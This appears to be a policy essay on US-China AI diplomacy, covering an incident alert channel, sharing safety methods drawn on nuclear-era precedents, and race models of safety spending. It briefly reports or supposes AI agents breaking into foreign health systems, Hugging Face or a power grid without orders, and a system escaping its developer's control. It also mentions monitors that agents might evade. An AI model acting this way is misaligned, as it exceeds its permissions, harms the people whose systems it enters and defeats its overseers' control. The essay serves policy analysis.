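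The Australian government did not learn of OpenAI's Medicare breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Earlier notice might well have kept this a technical matter between the company and the health department.

Australia is one of America's closest allies and had little reason to suspect an attack. Even so, a government that learns of a breach three months late has to ask what else it hasn't been told. Australian officials would struggle to tell a company that took three months to notice a breach from one that noticed at once and kept quiet. If the model had entered a Chinese health database, officials there might have found the traces in July and spent two months drawing their own conclusions.

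A direct line between governments would not have shortened most of this delay. The company has to notice the incident and tell its own government, which then has to decide what to do and send a message. If the company takes two months to notice, cutting the government's response from a day to an hour barely shortens the total. An incident channel therefore needs a domestic rule to support it, for example that developers must search their records regularly and report any unauthorised entry into a foreign system within 24 hours of finding it.

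The breach also shows why the threshold for reporting matters. A rule covering only incidents that caused deaths or large losses would not have applied to it. But if states had to report every unauthorised action abroad, officials might receive so many notices that they stopped reading them. A reasonable compromise would be to report any entry into a foreign government's systems or essential services, whether or not it did damage.

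### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but very little about it is public. The table separates what both governments have stated publicly from what only one has described.

| Date | Subject | On record from both governments | Described by one side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Humans should keep control over the decision to use them | |
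| May 2026 | Talks on AI | No formal agreement | Bessent said the two countries were discussing guardrails |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in or by November | The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | An agreement to establish one | Bessent said it would carry swift notice of serious incidents involving either country's models |
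| November 2026 | Military decisions | No joint text | Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved |

The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither government promised to tell the other anything.

The US and China discussed an official dialogue on AI when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The aim Bessent described at the time sounds more like exporting American rules than writing joint ones. He spoke of putting in place "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then taking them to the world (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

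On 20 September Bessent proposed the alert system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted. According to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the US and China had held their first dialogue on AI, though officials from both had met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI.

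After Xi's visit ended on 25 September, the White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their wording on the channel is the same except that the American text has "SI incidents" and the Chinese text has "AI incidents". Beijing's use of "AI" casts some doubt on the White House's claim that both sides had adopted "SI". The Chinese list also mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

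In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list the work on testing, according to EconoTimes.

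Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it.

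Bessent also gave two versions of the understanding. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and then says that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow an AI system to shoot down a drone or break into a network by itself, as long as nobody considered that a major operation. Jiang had warned in September that both countries could use the same phrase about human control to justify different amounts of autonomy, and wanted a shared definition. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November.

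The channel does not appear to be in operation. On 12 November the two countries were still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later there was no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, and neither government appears to have announced its opening since. It is also unclear whether the separate November exchange took place. The governments may have settled more in private, but officials probably still have no agreed form for reporting an incident. The two presidents' next chance to make progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

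### Getting an answer

Even after governments set up a channel, one side may not answer it. Lim and Kok point out that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade bombing, and the Chinese military refused the American call about the balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials do not want to talk to the United States in a crisis until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

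The two governments could partly avoid this problem by agreeing on the wording of the first messages now. A Chinese duty officer might then confirm receipt, or send a list of addresses, without asking permission. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly suggests naming contacts, agreeing on categories of incident and setting emergency procedures. Sun also thinks the two sides can do this without trusting each other first, as long as they recognise that they share some weaknesses.

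Choosing the contacts will be awkward. Bessent and He mainly handle economic policy, but an AI accident could involve the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or a power company. According to Baptista and Chen, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI in China, whereas several agencies share it in Washington.

The message also has to reach whoever is about to act on the alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off Norway and feared it was an American missile. President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier that it would launch a research rocket, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar operators.

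### False excuses

A state could also use the channel to cover up an attack. In May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the American space agency announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing when its pilot had trouble with his oxygen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. In 2023 China said its balloon over the United States was a weather airship blown off course, and the American government did not believe it.

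Before 2026, few officials would have believed that an AI agent had broken into a power grid without anyone's orders. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that explanation is plausible, which also makes it a better excuse for a government that did order an attack. A government might even give an agent vague instructions and weak restrictions, so that it could truthfully say nobody had ordered the attack.

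States could make a false claim of accident less useful by attaching the same duties to every intrusion, deliberate or not. The responsible state would have to stop the agent, hand over the technical details and pay for the repairs. An attacker that wanted long-term access to a network would then gain nothing by claiming an accident, but one that only wanted the grid to fail for one night, perhaps while its navy moved, might still find the claim worthwhile. A government told that an intrusion was accidental should therefore keep its defences on alert while it checks.

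### What the channel leaves out

A working channel would do most to ease the fear of accidents. Like any hotline, it would do almost nothing to ease the fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, because a developer that secretly built a far stronger model without any mishap would have nothing to report. Lonergan observes that neither the dialogue nor the channel would restrain AI development or change the balance of power. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok quote, also expects little change in the competition.

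The two governments have kept chip export controls separate from the alert system, and the September talks on the system did not cover them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A Chinese official could welcome the incident channel and still conclude that Washington was trying to hold China back.

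In a loss of control, the channel could carry a very valuable warning that a system has escaped and its developer can't stop it. Other governments could then look for copies and shut down the computers running them, which they might manage in the first hours but not after a week. But this is the message a government would least want to send, since it would be admitting a disaster and asking a rival for help. It might spend those first hours hoping its own engineers would solve the problem.

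## Giving safety technology to a rival

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. A government that fears a rival's accidents can also try to prevent them by sharing its methods for testing, monitoring and containing AI systems with that rival. It could do so out of self-interest, because an agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could damage American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones.

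Nuclear powers have faced a similar choice. An accidental nuclear explosion anywhere could start a war, which gives countries with good safety methods a reason to share them with everyone. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, thought they should: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." The United States has helped some countries and refused others, and Ding (2024) tries to explain why in *Keep your enemies safer*.

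### Ideas, skills and secrets

Earlier explanations focused on the donor's motives, such as the concern that helping a new nuclear power might look like approval of its weapons or reduce a president's support at home. Ding adds that the technology itself matters. A country can share a simple method by describing it, but a complex one also depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that experts learn through practice and can't fully write down. To share these skills, experts from both countries must work closely together, and the donor's experts must avoid revealing secrets about their own weapons as they teach. Ding argues that this requires trust, which only substantial technical cooperation can build.

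The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first ones were fairly simple, but engineers later built them deep into warheads so that thieves could not bypass them. Explaining such a lock could reveal how the warhead worked.

Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic information about the locks with the Soviet Union. The two countries came close to war over Berlin and Cuba in those years, but sharing the information needed little contact. In December 1962, a Pentagon official described the locks in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

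China asked for the same help and did not get it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and carried the request back to Washington. Officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This reason was doubtful because the treaty mainly forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

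Ding's Chinese case covers 1990 to 1999, when the United States again withheld complex methods. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of that time, had good reason to want to share them. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese warheads were apparently not "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off the explosives at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in working with the Americans on this, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and keeping track of nuclear material. By 1994 Hecker's team suspected that China might have got help with the locks from Russia instead.

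The United States also withheld complex safety methods from Pakistan between 1998, when Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and 2003. After the attacks of September 2001, it provided simpler help, including fences, detectors and training. The New York Times reported in 2007 that American officials had worried that sharing the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American warheads. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

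Russia did receive complex methods between 1994 and 2007. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, and they cooperated on both basic science and security. Hecker found that shared science could lead to cooperation on more sensitive subjects, which fits Ding's account of how trust develops.

But four cases can't settle the question, and Russia differed from China in other ways. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, so Washington was unusually afraid of losing track of Soviet weapons. Russia had also inherited the results of 715 nuclear tests, whereas China had carried out about 45, so Russia had less to learn from American secrets. American and Chinese scientists wanted closer contact, but Washington prevented it. Ding's theory explains why help with complex technology is difficult without such contact, but politics largely decided whether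 the contact could develop.

### Which AI safety methods could travel

Software makes Ding's test a little easier to pass. A developer can send a rival a complicated monitoring program in seconds, and the rival can run it without a visit from the people who wrote it. But the rival still has to adapt the program to its own models and learn which alarms matter. It may also share Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch, so it would want to read the code first.

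The table applies the test to some common methods.

| Method | What developers could publish | What close cooperation would need | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping test agents off the internet | Nearly everything, as a checklist | Nothing more | Almost none |
| Monitoring an agent with a second model | The idea and the code, but not settings that would help an agent evade it | Records of real agents at work | Small, though developers may give monitored agents harder jobs |
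| Testing for dangerous abilities | Questions about false or biased answers, but not about building weapons | The model itself, perhaps without its safeguards | Some, because testers look for ways to get the best out of a model |
| Training a model on people's ratings of its answers | The method, which is already public | The model and the details of its training | Large, because it makes models much more useful |
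| Finding and removing deception inside a model | General techniques | The model's weights and perhaps its training data | Uncertain, but understanding a model can help to improve it |

Some of the most useful help would have been very simple in 2026, when several of the worst incidents began with test agents that could reach the internet. A Chinese developer could learn from those failures by reading about them. The methods near the bottom of the table are more relevant to loss of control but much harder to share without exposing a valuable model.

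Published safety methods already spread between countries without any agreement between governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an AI Frontiers finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have become more like American and British ones and share some of their methods. But publishing a method does not ensure that developers use it. The paper also notes that Chinese developers have not systematically adopted tests for dangerous abilities.

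Safety and capability can be hard to separate even when the recipient is sincere. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's team that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. In 1996 China claimed to have tested a device with explosives that are much less likely to go off by accident. But Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whom Hecker cites, found that the tests of those years were also important in modernising the Chinese arsenal. One of them, which helped China work towards missiles with several warheads, took place during the week of Hecker's visit, and his hosts did not mention it.

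### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues look at what could go wrong if rivals did AI safety research together. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival catch up, or reveal other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner might also use its access to do harm. They weigh these risks in four areas.

Verification research is well suited to cooperation between rivals. A tool that confirms how much computing a training run used does not make the model any better, and both sides are more likely to trust a tool they built together. A dishonest partner could plant a flaw that would later let it cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

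Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or standards for protecting model weights, also look fairly safe because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. States and companies may try to bend such standards to suit their own industries, but that is a familiar problem.

Shared infrastructure is riskier. Software for running tests gives away little, but partners could use a jointly owned cluster of chips to train dangerous models as well as to do safety research. Bucknall and colleagues think partners would probably notice if one of them gained a large advantage this way.

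The risk of joint evaluations depends on what they test. Two governments could jointly test whether models give false answers in English and Chinese. Joint tests of hacking would be harder, since good questions reveal what their writers know. Testers also develop techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and these can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now include this in their models' standing instructions.

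Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider verification and protocols the easier areas, without ruling out the other two. However, they did not try to measure the benefits, and the safest cooperation may not be the most useful. For example, better verification would mainly help states check whether a rival was racing, but it would not stop a model from deceiving its developer.

Two international groups of scientists have proposed a similar list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both include verification, risk management standards, and risk evaluations. The 2026 edition compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. The comparison is too hopeful for governments that fear domination, because a rival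 could use safer AI to gain power over them, and Airbus faces no comparable threat from Boeing.

Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. Work that needs access to models is harder to arrange, even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. If they could not settle terms for public models, OpenAI is unlikely to give Moonshot access to an unreleased one.

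A government deciding whether to help has to compare the accidents it might prevent with the capabilities it might give away. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of a Chinese AI accident that would do 50 units of harm to the United States, and that their help would halve the chance. The help would then prevent an expected 2.5 units of harm. If a decisive Chinese lead would do the United States 100 units of harm, helping is worthwhile as long as it makes such a lead less than 2.5 percentage points more likely. But an official who shares Bessent's view of a Chinese lead would put that harm far above 100 units, and might refuse to share anything more than a checklist.

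### What an offer of help reveals

Giving a rival safety technology is reasonable evidence that the donor worries about shared dangers. It is poor evidence of restraint, because a state that planned to dominate its rival might offer the same help to avoid an accident that damaged its own hospitals and power grid. The offer also does little to show that the donor's developers are competent, unless they visibly use the technology themselves.

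The recipient may suspect that the helpers are spies, and in the nuclear case that suspicion would have been partly right. Agnew openly collected rocks at the Chinese test site and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 had links to foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker, who strongly supports cooperation, counts what it revealed about China's weapons programme among its main benefits.

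China also learned from the contact. Hecker believes that its scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people and did research, and that China later modeled its rebuilt weapons laboratories on American ones. This makes it harder to apply Ding's theory to AI, because the close contact that lets experts teach a complex safety method also shows visitors how a good laboratory works, and secrecy rules can't easily prevent that.

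A recipient might also suspect that the technology is meant to slow it down. If American officials urged Chinese developers to spend two months testing each model while restricting their access to chips, a Chinese official could easily see both as containment. The suspicion would be weaker if American developers already did the same tests and published the method for everyone. The early nuclear locks had this advantage, because the United States was putting them on its own weapons.

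Accusations of theft make sharing safety technology harder. An American company that believes a Chinese rival has copied its models will be reluctant to send it engineers. Lim and Kok describe such accusations over AI, along with experts' hopes for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

### How far nuclear cooperation survived

The American and Chinese governments worked together on nuclear security for many years. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to measure and track nuclear material. By 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long visits, and their group laid the foundations of China's system for safeguarding such material. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to combine these methods to protect a nuclear site.

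Cooperation between the weapons laboratories collapsed the next year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen designs for advanced American warheads. A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but thought it had probably used them to inform its own designs rather than to copy American warheads directly. The panel also pointed out that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety. Few politicians listened, and Washington discouraged further contact. Beijing broke off relations with the American laboratories.

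The two governments later tried to restart the programme but could not agree on the wording of a letter China wanted, which would state that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Obama administration did not supply the wording either, and the programme never resumed. Meanwhile, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's, though Hecker found little sign that the two sides discussed safety or security.

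Civilian cooperation lasted much longer. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American specialists helped improve security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Hecker believes the methods spread from civilian institutes to China's weapons sites, but he admits the Americans can't be sure, because they lost direct contact with those sites in 1999.

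Even the civilian work has now shrunk. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security. Experts still meet unofficially. In July 2026 they met at the jointly opened centre and discussed AI as well as new reactors.

This record suggests that safety cooperation can survive ordinary rivalry for decades if it stays civilian, but that a spying scandal can quickly end its most sensitive parts. Civilian and military AI are harder to separate, because companies sell the same models to hospitals and armed forces. A programme limited to models already on sale might be the nearest equivalent to the civilian nuclear work, though it would exclude the unreleased models that rivals fear most.

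American voters might tolerate some cooperation. A YouGov poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media found that 85 per cent of registered voters favoured working with China to reduce AI risks. But the question was general, and voters might feel differently if newspapers reported that a visiting Chinese engineer had copied a model.

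## When reassurance about racing and reassurance about safety conflict

Evidence that eases one fear about a rival's AI can worsen another. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model widely. It said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, so only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A Chinese official who fears accidents could take some comfort that OpenAI had tested for a dangerous ability and limited access to it. A colleague who fears domination would learn that an American company had an exceptionally good hacking tool and was choosing who could use it.

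### Four conflicts

Test results reveal a model's capabilities whenever the developer has to show what its safeguards prevent the model from doing. The developer could publish only the share of attacks the safeguards block, but a rival can't tell how much a 99 per cent block rate matters without knowing what the model could do when the other 1 per cent succeed.

Suppose a rival puts the chance of a serious American accident at 20 per cent and the chance of a decisive American lead at 10 per cent. A detailed test report lowers the first figure to 10 per cent and raises the second to 15. The rival's overall fear stays the same if it thinks domination would be twice as bad as an accident, and grows if it thinks domination would be three times as bad.

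Tight security causes a different conflict. It protects foreigners as well as the developer, since thieves could use a stolen model against hospitals in any country. Cutting a network off from the internet also helps keep a model from escaping. From abroad, though, a guarded site whose staff can't discuss their work looks much like a secret weapons project. Security also weakens some of the checks states could use now, because employees who risk prison for talking are less likely to report a hidden project or answer an inspector's questions.

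Merging a country's leading developers into one national project would stop them from racing each other and let the government impose a single set of safeguards. But suppose three American companies each have a third of the country's best chips. The merged project would have three times as many as any one of them had, and could run experiments that were too large for each company alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed rival would reasonably see a national superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. They also point out that whoever controlled a successful project would gain enormous power at home, which would make a coup more likely. Foreign governments should worry about that too, because a leader whom courts and legislatures can't restrain has less reason to keep promises made abroad.

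Better safety methods can also let a state go faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In one example, losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster. Both states can hold back from deploying the most powerful version available if doing so carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage of the race. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start taking a risk they had been avoiding.

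This effect, called risk compensation, disappears once the technology is safe enough. It also matters less between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway. In *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, the retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan makes a similar point about coded locks on nuclear weapons, which prevent unauthorised use but can also encourage a country to deploy and disperse its weapons.

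### A race in which safety costs performance

In these cases, one state learns more about another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether such knowledge makes a disaster more likely. In their model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability, *x*, which chance sets somewhere between zero and an upper limit. Each then chooses how much to spend on safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is what remains:

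*k* = *x* − *s*

A contest function turns performance into the first state's chance of winning:

e^(*d* × *k*₁) ÷ [e^(*d* × *k*₁) + e^(*d* × *k*₂)]

Here *d* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small advantage in performance matters. If one state's performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it has a 55 per cent chance of winning when *d* is 1 and a 98 per cent chance when *d* is 20.

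The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A winner that spent 0.7 on safety therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* is the enmity between the two. When *η* is 1, a state is indifferent between a disaster and its rival's safe victory.

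Suppose two states are equally capable and both know it. Each gains from spending a little more on safety until the lower chance of winning outweighs the lower chance of disaster. In equilibrium each spends 2 ÷ (*d* × *η*), or 1 if that is smaller. With *η* at 0.9, each spends the maximum when *d* is 1, but only 0.11 when *d* is 20. The table compares this with a race in which one state's capability is higher by 1, which is just enough for it to achieve complete safety and still match a rival that spends nothing on safety.

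| Decisiveness, *d* | Chance of winning with performance 0.2 higher | Chance of disaster, equal capabilities | Chance of disaster, one state ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 56% | 10% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% | 4% |

These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, as they could well be with AI, both states spend less on safety, because each gets less of the benefit from its own caution.

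### When it helps to know

If each state knows only its own capability, it has to choose its safety spending without knowing whether its rival is close behind. The effect of learning the truth is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied that case in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and the newer model gives the same results as theirs when *d* becomes extremely large. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities anywhere up to 1.44, two pairs of states would face these risks of disaster:

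| Capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 1.3 and 0.2 | 32% | 0% |

A state with a capability of 1.0 chooses a safety level of 0.53 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it learns that its rival is at 0.9, it must cut its safety level to 0.11 to stay ahead. A state at 1.3 that learns its rival is at 0.2 can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

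Knowledge therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and *d* determines which effect is larger on average. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure lowers the average risk when *d* is below 6 and raises it above that. As *d* falls, states that know they are equal quickly become more careful, because cutting corners no longer helps them much to win. States that are guessing about each other change their behaviour more slowly. In the extreme case, where luck plays no part, the two effects almost cancel and the average risk is about 49 per cent with or without disclosure. Disclosure therefore does most harm in races that are very decisive but still depend partly on luck.

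Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing a rival's capability could increase the danger when enmity was high. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this finding depends on assuming that luck plays very little part, but real research usually involves a lot of luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American intelligence greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so honest figures might have slowed the race. Accurate information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik revealed a fairly small Soviet lead and Washington hurried to launch its own satellite. These examples fit the model, but they are a weak test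 of it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, both states always know their relative positions, and the most dangerous competitor can be a capable laggard that has a chance of winning only if it cuts corners on safety. When enmity is high, the risk falls if such a laggard catches up, because it can then compete without cutting corners. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the race is safer while the gap lasts. The conclusions probably differ because Stafford and colleagues let states wait and learn, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues have them choose once. An evaluator who announced that China was slightly behind could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which model is more accurate.

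It is also unclear how decisive the race for AI is. If AI takes over AI research and small leads grow quickly, *d* is high, and publishing precise information about capabilities could be dangerous when the leaders are close. If progress is gradual, as many Chinese scientists expect, openness should help. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners merely because it believed its rival thought the race was decisive. American talk of winning could therefore make Chinese developers less careful, even if they expected slow progress.

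The model also leaves out agreements to hold back, which work only if each state can see whether the other is cheating.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

A state may want to prove that it is keeping a promise and still refuse to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces.

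Suppose inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation to deter cheating. If any inspection with more than a 40 per cent chance of catching one would also expose the host's air defences, no agreement can satisfy both sides. If the host moves its air defences away from the inspected site and can then accept inspections with up to a 70 per cent chance, any detection rate between 60 and 70 per cent would satisfy both.

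Coe and Vaynman's model implies that without this trade-off, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they would allow enough monitoring to catch any cheating immediately. This assumes that monitoring can be nearly perfect, which is doubtful for AI.

Iraq shows how badly a state can fare when it has suspended its weapons programmes but fears inspection. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had previously hidden such programmes, so they did not take the lack of evidence as a sign of innocence, and the United States invaded in 2003.

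The trade-off is worse when a forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for civilian work, and when the same site holds other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) develops this point for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors must look more closely if the two uses are hard to tell apart, as they are with AI, and they will see more secrets if the technology is already used throughout the economy and the armed forces, as AI is.

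Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail for this reason. For an agreement limited to superintelligence, they suggest that states could avoid training their strongest models in the data centres that run military AI. An inspector could then examine the training without learning what the army was doing. This would help protect military secrets, but the developer's methods would still be on the site, and a rival might value those more.

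### What Pakistan would not show

Safety assistance can involve the same trade-off even when nobody is trying to limit weapons. For example, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons after September 2001. According to Khan, who once directed arms control affairs for the body that manages those weapons, Pakistan accepted training but declined technology it considered intrusive or a danger to secrecy.

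By late 2007 the United States had spent almost $100 million on the programme, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007). But in many cases Pakistan would not show American officials how or where it used the equipment they supplied, because that could reveal the locations of its weapons or how much new bomb fuel it was making. Many in Pakistan's military suspected that the United States' real aim was to find the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it.

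The Americans had paid for better security but could not confirm they had got it. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official said. Two American intelligence assessments that November judged the arsenal safe under current conditions, so Washington had some reassurance without full access. But some American experts said they were less able to look into the laboratories that enriched uranium.

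Pakistan's Foreign Office called the newspaper's account distorted. It described the help as rudimentary training and basic equipment, and said Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear (Dawn, *N-weapons security report distorted*, 2007). Khan thought Pakistan was unlikely to accept foreign sensors at any sensitive site, but might accept them at ports or on major bridges, where they could detect smuggling without revealing much about the arsenal.

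A Chinese AI developer might similarly let foreigners check how it monitors a model already on sale, but refuse them access to the computers where it trains the next one. Foreign governments would most like to check its safeguards at those computers.

### AI and the codes that protect secrets

Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and government messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found using an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk.

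Later findings were more sensitive. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further research to a small team working closely with the agency.

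Accounts differ on whether the companies stopped. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether every company had paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) describes Reuters reporting that all three companies had paused. Reuters also said the NSA was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work with AI, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look for itself at any significant findings.

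Restricting access to the findings is prudent, because if a company published a practical way to break common encryption before people had replaced it, criminals everywhere could use it. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A Chinese official could conclude that American intelligence was about to get exclusive use of the most valuable spying tool in decades, one that might even reach military command networks. This is an inference about how the arrangement would look from Beijing, not evidence that the NSA plans to use the findings this way or that Chinese officials have said so.

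The official would see the same secrecy whether Washington wanted to protect the world's encryption or exploit its weaknesses, so secrecy alone proves very little. The NSA's public warning in early December is better evidence of a defensive purpose. Foreign governments could read it and upgrade their own encryption, which would leave the NSA with fewer messages to break. Upgrading would not protect messages that American agencies had already recorded. A suspicious official might also ask whether the NSA already knew of a weakness in the replacement encryption, since an AI model had just helped to weaken one of the newer schemes.

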